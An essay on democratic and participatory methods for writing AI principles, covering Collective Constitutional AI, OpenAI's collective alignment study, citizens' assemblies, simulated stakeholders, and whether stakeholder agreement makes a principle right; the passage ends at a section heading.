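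### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and the model learns during training to prefer answers that fit them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited members of the American public to write such a list. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) presented this as a way to explore how democratic processes could influence AI development.

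For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race because the company's tools did not track it. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, since a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable but excluded people whom AI may affect even if they have taken no interest in it.

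Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and asked everyone to cast 30 votes before adding anything. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant, 275 statements remained.

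One statement it removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the chatbot had no way to do so. An AI agent with an email account could report such activity, so a team repeating the exercise today would have to put the statement to a vote.

A consultation of this size is very good at picking up rare concerns, because a random sample of 1,002 people will almost certainly include someone with a concern that only 1% of the population holds. But enough participants also have to vote for that concern for it to be kept.

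### How votes became principles

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". Software sorted participants into two groups, of 708 and 386 people, based on how they voted. These add up to slightly more than the reported number of participants. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that does.

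Suppose 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even though about 76% of all participants support it. The lowest score that got a statement into the public constitution was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

The team based that threshold on Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, and took the highest-scoring public statements until it also had 95. Huang and colleagues explain that there was no "true" cut-off and that this one made the two constitutions easier to compare. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, more of the public's ideas would have passed.

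*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than majority rule, since a statement with 76% support can fail. But it protects only minorities large and distinctive enough to shape one of the two groups. If 40 people in the larger group reject a statement that everyone else supports, they lower that group's support by less than six points. Other minorities depend on the majority's goodwill, which they sometimes had. For example, one of the public's principles is that responses should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities.

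Scores near the threshold are also less certain than you would expect from a sample of a thousand, because no participant voted on every statement. Each statement received an average of no more than about 139 votes, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller group. If 42 of those 49 agreed, the 95% confidence interval for support across the whole of the smaller group would run from about 73% to 93%.

After the vote, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training, so participants did not vote on the final wording. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

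### What the public's rules changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. The marginalised groups in the STELA study also wanted impartial answers, so this preference is probably not specific to them.

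Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found them similarly helpful and almost equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness scores corresponds to choosing one model over the other about 53% of the time. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability. It also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real, while the other model declined to answer the question.

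The model trained on the public's rules matched Americans' views on opinion-poll questions slightly less well than the other model did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which is consistent with its principles on impartiality.

The experiment could not show how closely either model followed its principles, because the team had no direct measure of this. *Collective Constitutional AI* also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution.

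### OpenAI's participants in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people to judge example answers rather than review the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings.

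The researchers had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree with people about half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

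The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the project, lists these outcomes.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
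| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, if it does not exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work on safeguards |

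The first proposal clarified an existing rule, while the second would have changed one. OpenAI had said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the most authority.

OpenAI had a serious reason for refusing tailored political content. Participants judged each answer on its own, and someone who likes a tailored message in one conversation may not be thinking of a campaign that sends a million versions. OpenAI also prohibits campaigns from using its tools to make individualised or segmented messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first. But the researchers did not show the participants their final proposals, and the participants might have accepted this reasoning or found fault with it.

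### Public input in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) reported that public feedback, including from efforts to gather "democratic inputs", had led to many changes. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final updates.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the new constitution Anthropic published in January, lists five named people, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as its authors, and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. Two months later, Anthropic released a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic describes it as the largest qualitative study of its kind on its *Societal Impacts* page, and reports in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the participants came from 159 countries.

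That is about 80 times as many people as in the 2023 experiment, from far more countries. But all of them used Claude and chose to accept the invitation, so their answers can't show what people who avoid chatbots want. They also described hopes rather than voting on rules. For example, a worker in Colombia was glad of the time to cook with her mother, which is useful for Anthropic to know but doesn't establish how Claude should behave.

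Mass consultation brings in many more people and, if organisers recruit them carefully, a sample more representative of the population, but it doesn't give participants control over the result. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, asks, for example, whether outsiders who examine Claude's constitution will have meaningful authority to amend it.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is much smaller, but its members have time to learn about a subject and argue about it. Organisers typically choose them by stratified random selection. They send invitations to people picked at random, then ask those who accept about characteristics such as age, gender and education. They divide the volunteers into groups, or strata, by these characteristics and draw members at random from each. If 30% of adults are over 60, an assembly of 40 gets 12 people over 60, whatever their share of the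 volunteers.

In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, worked with researchers at the University of Geneva and the organisation Demoscan to organise a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. According to the Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the project drew on a survey of 734 residents and the deliberations of 40 randomly selected citizens. The assembly produced 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

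Those themes already appear in published lists of principles. The assembly's contribution is more likely to be the details of the proposals and the reasons behind them.

### What deliberation adds to a poll

The survey gives a better estimate of how many people hold an opinion. For a reported share of 50%, the margin of error is about four percentage points with a random sample of 734 people, compared with about 15 points with 40 people.

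An assembly is better than a poll at dealing with conflicts between principles. Suppose a poll finds that 90% of people want chatbots to keep conversations private, and 85% want them to alert someone if a user may be about to attempt suicide. A chatbot can't always do both. Members of an assembly could question a psychiatrist and a privacy lawyer, and hear from someone who would never have confided in a chatbot that might report them. They could then propose when a chatbot should alert someone, and whom.

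Neither Anthropic's voters nor OpenAI's participants had to settle such a conflict. Huang and colleagues describe platforms like Polis as an attempt to combine counting preferences with weighing arguments, but someone who votes "disagree" on a statement doesn't have to answer the person who wrote it.

Deliberation also makes an assembly less like the public. After several sessions with experts, the 40 members know more than their neighbours and may have changed their minds. Their proposals show what a cross-section of people concluded after hearing particular speakers, so the organisers who chose the speakers may have influenced the proposals considerably.

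### When people refuse the invitation

Organisers can choose whom to invite at random, but the people invited decide whether to accept. Suppose half of a region's residents trust public institutions, and the organisers invite 10,000 residents at random. Of those invited, 6% of the people who trust institutions accept, compared with 2% of those who don't.

| | Invited | Volunteers | Expected seats out of 40 |
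|---|---|---|---|
| Trust institutions | 5,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Distrust institutions | 5,000 | 100 | 10 |

These figures are invented, but they show why matching a panel by age, gender and education may not be enough. If trusting people are more willing to take part in every age group and at every education level, the panel can match the census exactly and still have three trusting members for every distrustful one. In a panel on AI, that imbalance could easily affect how much members want to leave to regulators.

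Organisers can reduce the problem by asking volunteers some of the questions from a population survey and also stratifying the selection by their answers, although some people refuse surveys too. EPFL AI Center's English announcement says the 40 Swiss members represent the diversity of the population, but it doesn't give the refusal rate or the characteristics used to select them.

A randomly chosen panel can miss small minorities even if nobody refuses to take part. Suppose 12 of the home-care agency's 400 clients have no phone. If the agency chose a panel of 12 clients at random, the chance of including at least one client without a phone would be about 31%. The agency could reserve a seat for one of them, but only if it already knew that having a phone mattered.

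Choosing panel members by a well-run lottery mainly corrects for organisers' habit of inviting people they know. The members still have no mandate from other citizens, and politicians can ignore their recommendations. The EPFL AI Center calls the Swiss report a "compass" for policymakers, who are not bound by it.

### Simulated stakeholders

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, September 2026) proposes using AI models to prepare for risk workshops and tests the idea on companion chatbots. The tool can start with five roles, such as developers, end users and regulators. A language model plays each role and suggests other people who affect the system or are affected by it, and the tool repeats this with the new roles. It then connects the simulated stakeholders in a network, where each one sees risks raised by some of the others before adding its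 own.

The researchers tried several networks and ways of ranking the results. They got the most novel risks when they used a network of close-knit clusters with a few links between them and gave priority to stakeholders who connected separate groups. For example, a simulated parent warned that a child might rely too heavily on the chatbot and neglect real relationships.

For comparison, 45 AI practitioners had named 244 risks in eight workshops, and five outside experts had rated them. The researchers matched 108 of these risks (44%) to ones the AI systems produced, and found no match for the other 136. They scored the systems only on the matched risks, where their network beat a single model by about 1.1 points on a five-point novelty scale. This score measures how well a system finds unusual risks that people had also thought of, and doesn't cover ideas that only the AI had.

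Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the tool helps people think. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five teams started from risks the practitioners had named and six from risks the simulation had produced. The teams then worked through three layers of consequences by repeatedly asking what would happen next.

| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Simulated list |
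|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The result is promising, but there were so few teams that two or three talkative ones could account for much of the difference, and naming more risks doesn't necessarily mean naming better ones. The starting list may also have steered the teams, since those with the simulated list named more social, economic and environmental harms, while those with the practitioners' list named slightly more privacy and security risks.

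Zhou and colleagues acknowledge five limits. Simulated stakeholders lack the lived experience and authority of real ones. The workshops with young users included no clinicians or social workers. The language model and the researchers' design choices can introduce bias, including caricatures of marginalised groups. The networks simplify how people influence one another. The study covered only companion chatbots. The researchers warn against giving the results to auditors or regulators "as a substitute for authentic stakeholder evidence or testimony".

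### Five answers from one model

Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, went further and used AI models to simulate an entire Delphi panel. In an earlier study, 24 experts had answered 180 questions about AI in pathology by 2030 and reached consensus on 141 (78.3%). In 2024, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. They asked each model every question five times at each of three "temperature" settings, which control how much its answers vary.

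At every setting, every model reached consensus on more questions than the experts did, but this is a weak sign of quality. At the lowest temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so consensus is almost guaranteed. Pantanowitz and colleagues say that the repeated answers are not independent expert opinions, but they treated the answers as independent observations in their statistics. Five answers are also too few to compare reliably with those of 24 experts, since the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

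The study compared the models' forecasts with experts' forecasts, not with what happened. According to the prompt shown in the paper, the models had to predict what will happen by 2030, not what they would like to happen, so the study offers little evidence about ethical judgements. Current models are much more capable than those from 2024 and might make better forecasts, but asking one of them five times would still produce only one model's view.

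Pantanowitz and colleagues suggest that AI could one day stand in for an expert panel, after more validation. They also describe an earlier, failed attempt to replicate individual experts in case some could not attend.

### Ideas, testimony and consent

Simulated participants are most useful for generating ideas, because people can check an idea wherever it came from. Suppose the home-care agency asks a language model to play a client who has no phone, and the model produces a warning that the ranking will overlook such clients. The agency can check its records, and if the warning is true, it is as valuable as if a client had given it. The simulation may also show the agency which clients to invite.

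A care agency that uses a model to simulate clients can't treat the model's replies as testimony. The simulated client might say that a carer came three hours late on Tuesday, but there was no such visit. A real client who said this would be describing her own experience, and the agency could ask her what those three hours were like.

A model also cannot consent on anyone's behalf. If the simulated client accepts the principle about "less or later care", the agency has learned at most what a model predicts a client would say. None of the 12 clients without phones has accepted the principle. The agency could ask them in person, since its carers already visit them at home.

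## Do principles made for one setting hold in another?

Suppose the 12 clients without phones accept the home-care agency's principle that nobody should get less or later care because they cannot supply information in the form the system accepts. A hospital that had no part in writing the principle then wants to adopt it for an AI system that schedules outpatient appointments.

The more specific a principle is, the more it tends to depend on the setting it was written for. The hospital could borrow a more general principle, such as "treat patients fairly", but that would not help its schedulers decide what to do. Or it could copy the agency's requirement that carers file reports for clients without phones. That requirement is clear but useless to the hospital, because most outpatients have no carer.

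### Why general principles settle so little

Tom Beauchamp, who wrote the standard textbook of biomedical ethics with James Childress, defends universal principles. He traces the field's four standard principles to a common morality that is "applicable to all persons in all places", in a passage quoted in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025). *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, a review of 227 articles, seems to support his view, since every ethical concern in those articles fitted under at least one of the four principles.

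Almost any ethical concern has something to do with doing good, avoiding harm, respecting choices or being fair, so it is not very impressive that these four principles fit a new setting. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* quotes an old complaint by the philosophers Clouser and Gert that the four are "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters". For example, a hospital could accept all four and still not know whether its system may put patients who book online ahead of those who call.

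Guidance that goes into detail on one case is also less useful as a standard that people can apply repeatedly across many, as Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) point out in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*. An organisation with 300 AI systems needs such a standard because it can't hold a separate round of workshops for each one.

### Specification

In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson described a method he called specification, which narrows a general principle by adding clauses about what it requires, of whom and in which circumstances. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) gives a medical example. Doctors can specify "respect patients' autonomy" as a duty to follow the advance directives of patients who were competent when they wrote them but no longer are.

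Richardson set three conditions for narrowing a norm. Anything that satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original, if we read both as having no exceptions. The new clauses must add substance and not just make an exception, so "be transparent, except about errors" doesn't count. They must also be relevant to the original norm, which excludes "be transparent on Tuesdays".

David DeGrazia applied the idea to medical ethics, and Beauchamp and Childress took it up in later editions of their textbook. According to *Compassionate Principlism*, they use specification to develop policies and balancing to decide particular cases. Their example of balancing is a conflict too particular for a hospital policy to cover. A doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She considers whether the library can wait and whether a colleague could take over.

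### "Be transparent" in a clinic and on a film site

Suppose a clinic uses AI to suggest diagnoses and a streaming company uses it to recommend films. Both accept the principle "be transparent", which they might specify as follows.

| | Clinic | Film recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells whom | The doctor tells the patient | The company tells the subscriber |
| What | That AI suggested the diagnosis, how confident it was and which findings counted most | Whether the film is there because of the subscriber's viewing history or because a studio paid |
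| When | Before they agree on a treatment | Next to each recommendation |
| Why | So that they can catch a mistake | So that the subscriber can tell advice from advertising |

If the clinic used the film company's rule, a patient might learn that the system had used her blood tests, but not that its confidence was only 55%. The clinic's rule would require the film company to tell viewers how confident the system was before they could watch a comedy.

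The clinic could also specify transparency as a website notice saying that it uses AI. This specification is weak, but it arguably meets all three of Richardson's conditions. Furlan raises the general problem that a principle can have many specifications, and Richardson's followers have not fully explained how to choose between them. Furlan also reports the objection that specification hides a ranking, because anyone who adds clauses until two principles no longer conflict has decided which one takes priority. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) concludes that specifying and balancing both depend on an account of what is good for people, which the four principles lack.

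The last row of the table is a partial answer. A website notice would not help anyone catch a wrong diagnosis, so it fails to serve the purpose the clinic gave. People can still disagree about the purpose, but that is an important question to argue about.

Furlan defends a deeper objection, the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that no finite set of clauses can capture a moral idea. People recognise kindness in new situations without being able to list everything that makes an act kind, and any list they wrote would eventually be wrong about some act. If the thesis is right, a rule that has worked well in one clinic for years may fail in the next. That is a good reason to state the purpose with the rule, and to let someone depart from the rule when following it would defeat that purpose.

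A setting can also be much smaller than an industry. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) specify seven principles for chatbots that talk to people in a warm, human-like way. They distinguish five situations in which users are vulnerable, including physical danger, emotional strain and growing attachment to the chatbot. When a user is in immediate physical danger, avoiding harm means interrupting the conversation and giving emergency contacts, but if the same user is living with chronic pain, it means offering practical help without treating every conversation as a crisis.

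Xu and colleagues object to sorting users into vulnerable groups. A 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse belongs to several groups, whose rules may conflict. But they keep age as a reason for extra protection of children, because a chatbot's effect on a child's idea of relationships may never show up in what the child types. They reach their requirements by argument and say that specification is a matter of judgement, not deduction, so another team could start from the same seven principles and end up with different requirements.

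### Four ways to fail

The value behind a principle may be irrelevant in a new setting. One of Xu and colleagues' seven principles is that a system should strengthen people's relationships with one another. That principle matters a lot for a companion chatbot but hardly at all for software that detects card fraud.

People may also share a value but prioritize it differently, as Carroll and colleagues' Australian and Chinese respondents did with privacy. Practitioners' priorities also vary. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in one study put fairness and transparency below reliability and safety, while those in another put fairness and transparency among the concepts they valued most.

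A change of meaning is harder to notice, because the word stays the same. Hardman and Hutchinson, in *Rules, practices and principles*, argue that principles get their meaning from the practices around them. In a clinic, "consent" usually involves a conversation with a professional who has a duty to explain, while on a streaming site people tick a box to dismiss the request. A company that copies "obtain consent" from medical ethics may therefore ask for consent without having that conversation.

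Finally, people in two settings may share a value, give it the same priority and understand it the same way, yet need to act on it differently. A large hospital can have a second doctor check an AI system's diagnosis, while a rural clinic with only one doctor might instead arrange a video call with a colleague elsewhere.

These failures need different repairs. The rural clinic needs a new requirement, but it should keep human review as a principle. A survey that asks people to rate principles can reveal a difference in priority, but it will usually miss the other three failures.

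### What 1,002 South Koreans thought important

Lee, Yoo and Kim (2025), in *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics*, surveyed the South Korean public on AI in health care. In January 2023, a survey company emailed 2,824 adults from its online panel, with quotas for region, sex and age, and 1,002 completed the questionnaire. Respondents rated 17 principles from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 100-point scale.

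Privacy scored highest at 83.9, followed by safety and security at 83.7 and legal duties at 83.4. Accessibility got 78.1 and inclusiveness 76.6. The range is 7.3 points, less than one step on the original scale, so respondents considered every principle on the list important.

Survey respondents also said which principles should have priority in each of five uses. The table shows the percentages for the three principles that ranked highest overall.

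| Use of AI | Safety and security | Reliability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with diagnosis | 16.1% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Helping doctors decide | 14.1% | 13.0% | 10.8% |
| Helping with treatment | 15.4% | 12.9%* | 7.2%* |
| Managing people's health | 13.6% | 12.7% | 14.1% |
| Health consultations | 11.8% | 11.7% | 14.4% |

*The paper gives 12.9% for privacy, but its totals across the five uses add up only if that figure is for reliability, which leaves 7.2% for privacy.

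With this correction, privacy was twice as likely to get priority in consultations as in treatment. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety comes first when lives are at stake and privacy comes first in preventive care. The evidence for the claim about preventive care is weak. If each person made one choice per use, privacy led in health management by about five people out of 1,002, which could be chance, as could its lead in consultations.

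The same few principles stayed near the top, though their order changed a little. But all five uses were in health care. Jakesch and colleagues found larger shifts between a bank and a film service, and a Korean survey covering both might find them too. The sample also came from an online panel in which more than three-quarters of people had been to college.

### A method for the armed forces

The other approach is to keep an official list of principles and work out what it requires in each setting. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, propose a three-step method for this, using the UK Ministry of Defence's AI principles as their example.

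In the first step, abstraction, an ethics board divides an AI system's life into stages, from procurement through design and use to retirement. For each stage, it identifies the ethical risks and who is accountable for them. The board needs enough stages to reveal the risks, but not so many that the guidance becomes unmanageable.

In the second step, the board interprets each principle by its purpose, much as some courts interpret a constitution. It asks which values and rights the principle protects, then sets requirements that a system must meet before it can move to the next stage. One of the ministry's principles, human-centricity, requires it to consider how AI affects everyone from its own staff to the targets of military action. Before buying a system, the ministry might therefore need a risk analysis with a plan to reduce the risks, and evidence that the supplier shares information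 when asked.

In the third step, balancing, the board decides which principle takes precedence under which conditions and how strictly a system must meet each requirement. If a supplier won't explain how its product works, it may be impossible to tell who is responsible for a mistake. The board could allow some flexibility if the product schedules lorry repairs, but almost none if it helps select targets.

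Much depends on the board's independence. Taddeo and colleagues want the board to include military, legal and ethical experts, technology suppliers, civil society and organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. An outside board makes it harder for the ministry to choose a convenient interpretation. It also prevents what they call ethics devolution, in which an institution leaves hard moral choices to employees without the training or time to make them.

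The requirements in the article are hypothetical, because no such board has written them. The article doesn't settle who would appoint the board's members. Civilians in a war zone are unlikely to be given a seat on it, so civil society groups would have to speak for them. The article discloses that the UK defence establishment funded the research and that Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board. Still, the method is specific about how to turn a principle into a requirement, and Taddeo and colleagues say it would work with any list of principles and in other high-risk fields, such as health care.

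### Six workshops in Geneva

In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues at Geneva University Hospitals offer other hospitals a procedure without asking them to accept their own results. They recommend a panel of about 30 people, including clinicians, technical staff, patients, carers and students, working in mixed groups of five to ten through six one-hour workshops.

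| Workshop | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Participants write down what they like, dislike and want to know about AI, with no framework to start from |
| 2 | They sort possible transparency measures into essential, useful and accessory |
| 3 | For five clinical uses, they rate the risk and the least transparency they would accept |
| 4 | They repeat the ratings after a briefing on what AI explanations can and can't do |
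| 5 | Lawyers answer the questions that have come up |
| 6 | Participants vote on concrete solutions |

Another hospital would keep the order and the rating scales but write its own cases, legal questions and solutions, and adapt the wording of the measures.

In Geneva, 84% of participants called human review of an automated decision essential. The minimum transparency they would accept rose from an average of 6.5 out of 10 for a public chatbot to 7.7 for treatment recommendations. More than half of that rise came between the chatbot and the next use, a tool that summarises documents for doctors. The average rose only 0.03 points from diagnosis to treatment, while individual ratings typically varied by two to four points. For human review alone, demand was highest for triage, where AI helps decide which patients to see first.

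The team drew up its list for the second workshop from a Swiss government standard, the EU's AI Act and an American transparency index. Participants kept bringing up data confidentiality and patient consent, which the list didn't cover, and the team added both measures in the final workshop. A hospital that had adopted the list without holding the discussions might not have noticed that they were missing.

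### Can a procedure transfer better than its results?

Bjelogrlic and colleagues say that the protocol is worth reusing, but that the figures apply only locally. This is a sensible way to deal with differences in meaning and action between settings, because nurses in a rural clinic know better than anyone in Geneva what human review could look like there at night.

But the evidence comes from one hospital, so the claim that the protocol will work in another is still a prediction. Procedures also contain assumptions. This one puts patients and doctors in the same group, which may discourage open disagreement in a hospital where nobody contradicts a consultant. It also focuses on transparency from the start, although people elsewhere might care more about cost or about whether to use AI at all.

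To make results comparable, the team also suggests that a second site start its second workshop from Geneva's list of measures and add any local ones. Participants would then spend much of that hour reacting to Geneva's conclusions. Yet the site may add, merge or drop workshops, and one of the protocol's design principles is that "every verdict is a result". That attitude suits exploration, but it makes it hard to say what would count as the protocol failing.

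### Weak local standards or one culture's priorities

If each site decides for itself what a principle requires, some will require very little. A hospital short of staff may sincerely conclude that it can do without human review. Blanchard and colleagues make this criticism of guidance from the US Defense Department, which leaves decisions about what is ethically acceptable to researchers, developers and operators who may lack the expertise. They accept this approach for research in general but not for defence.

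Panels can also set low standards for harms that fall on other people. In Geneva, only 4% of participants rated information about AI's environmental impact as essential, and nobody drafted a solution for it. In South Korea, inclusiveness was at the bottom of the ratings. Lee and colleagues treated this as evidence of the public's priorities, but kept the principle on other grounds. They called for education, noting that the country has a growing number of foreign residents.

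The opposite worry is that universal lists reflect the priorities of a few rich countries. A rule can do harm where its assumptions don't hold. For example, a privacy rule might let a hospital explain an AI system's diagnosis only to the patient. If she expects her daughters to help her decide what to do, the hospital can't explain the diagnosis to them, which makes it harder for them to help.

I think preventing weak standards matters more when a harm is serious or falls on people who had no say, and avoiding imposed priorities matters more on most other questions. In practice, that means outsiders set a few minimum requirements, which a site can exceed but not lower. These should describe what people must be able to do, such as find out that AI influenced a decision about them and have a person review it. The site can decide whether that happens by letter, by phone or in person with family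 present.

The people who write the minimum set of principles also come from a particular setting, which is a reason to keep the set short, publish the argument for each item and let sites challenge it. "We do things differently here" is a poor challenge if the people disadvantaged by the local practice never had a say in it.

### A test that a principle can fail

A team that claims its principle holds in another setting should say in advance what would prove that claim wrong. For the home-care principle, the hospital could recruit 12 people who had no part in writing it, including patients who struggle with forms, phones or the local language. Someone outside the agency would write 20 short cases about outpatient appointments, some of them awkward. The panel would discuss its worries about the cases before seeing the principle, then split into two groups of six, which would apply it separately.

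| What might not transfer | Question | The principle fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Whom would this principle protect here? | Neither group can name a patient |
| Meaning | What does it require in this case? | The groups give different answers in more than 6 cases |
| Priority | Should something else come first? | Both groups say yes in more than 5 cases |
| Action | Could this hospital do it? | Staff find no workable way in more than 2 cases |

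I would also fail the principle if following it causes serious harm in even one case, whatever the counts. The exact limits are open to argument, but the hospital has to set them before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to treat seven disagreements as close enough to pass.

An unclear principle is more likely to pass by chance when the test uses fewer cases, even if the allowed share of disagreements stays the same. Suppose the wording is so unclear that the groups would agree on only half of all cases. The principle would still pass about 6% of the time with 20 cases and a limit of six disagreements, and about 17% of the time with ten cases and a limit of three.

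One case might be a man who has no blood test for the system to read because he is terrified of needles. One group says he should keep his place in the queue. The other says the doctors can't treat him safely without the result itself. The agency never had to separate information from the form it comes in, because a carer or relative could always report a client's needs another way. The hospital could limit the principle to cases where another form of the information would do, and would then need new cases to test the new wording.

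## Does agreement among stakeholders make a principle right?

Suppose the home-care principle passes the hospital's test, so people in two settings now agree with it. Their agreement shows what they think, but whether the agency and the hospital ought to follow the principle is a moral question. A critic who never agreed to it can fairly ask for a reason.

### The missing premise

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume observed that premises about how things are never entail a conclusion about how they ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on AI systems that learn values from human choices, explains that reaching such a conclusion requires a moral "bridge premise", which more data can't supply. People may pick an answer out of conviction, on a whim, to fit in or because they misunderstood the question. Even if researchers knew the reason, they still wouldn't know whether people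 should have picked that answer. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* quotes the neuroethicist Joshua Greene, who accepts the same limit on what scientific findings can show about morality.

An argument from a workshop's consensus therefore needs three lines:

1. Most participants endorse this principle.
2. A moral premise connects what participants endorse with what people ought to do.
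3. So people ought to follow this principle.

The simplest way to fill in the second line is to say that whatever most affected people endorse is right, but then a majority could never wrong anyone by endorsing a rule. Suppose the agency asks all 400 clients whether carers should file reports for the 12 who have no phone. This would take five minutes a day for each of the 12, an hour in total, or about nine seconds from each of the other 388 clients' daily visits. The 388 all vote against it, a 97% majority that would satisfy any of the usual consensus thresholds. As a result, a man without a phone stays in bed until noon, though he needs help as urgently as his neighbours.

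A better premise has to explain why agreement matters without having that result. There are four main candidates.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement among stakeholders might be evidence that a principle is right, much as agreement between witnesses is evidence that something happened. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes this view of human preferences, calling them "evidence relevant to alignment" but not the final standard for it.

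The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose also that each person has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that it doesn't depend on whether anyone else is right. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

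If three people are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6^3) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6^2 × 0.4), so the majority is right about 65% of the time. The second column of the table shows the same calculation for larger groups.

| People voting | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, with a shared briefing |
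|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

The last column shows the results when people's judgments are not independent. Everyone hears the same briefing, which is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. People are right 70% of the time after a sound briefing and 20% of the time after a misleading one, so on average each person is still right 60% of the time. But a misleading briefing leads most people to the wrong answer at once, so adding voters cannot raise the majority's chance of being right above 80%.

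Workshops have many such shared influences. In the Montréal workshops on co-producing AI, for example, every session opened with a summary of the same literature review. Secret voting doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never speak to one another can still rely on the same evidence and concepts.

It is also doubtful that people are right more than half the time on moral questions. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that nearly everyone in some past societies believed that women were subordinate to men. On a question like that, adding voters makes the group more likely to be wrong, as in the third column. Nobody can measure how often a group is right on moral questions, because there is nowhere to look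 up the answers. The agency's clients may not even have been voting on what is right. If each voted for longer visits for themselves, the result shows what suits 388 people but doesn't show whether longer visits are fair.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, raise two further difficulties with using the theorem to argue for public participation. An expert-only panel could appeal to it too. The theorem also requires a correct answer, while many people favour participation because they doubt that moral questions have one. The second difficulty is less serious than it looks because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct answer could be a standard that a society has built for itself, as long as it exists before the vote. But then a team can't claim both that its workshop discovered the right principle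 and that the workshop's agreement made it right.

Agreement among stakeholders is some evidence that a principle is right, and it is better evidence when people with different information and interests reach it separately. If night carers, clients and hospital schedulers who have never met all object to the same practice, their agreement should count for more than a show of hands among 40 people in one room.

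### Agreement after a fair discussion

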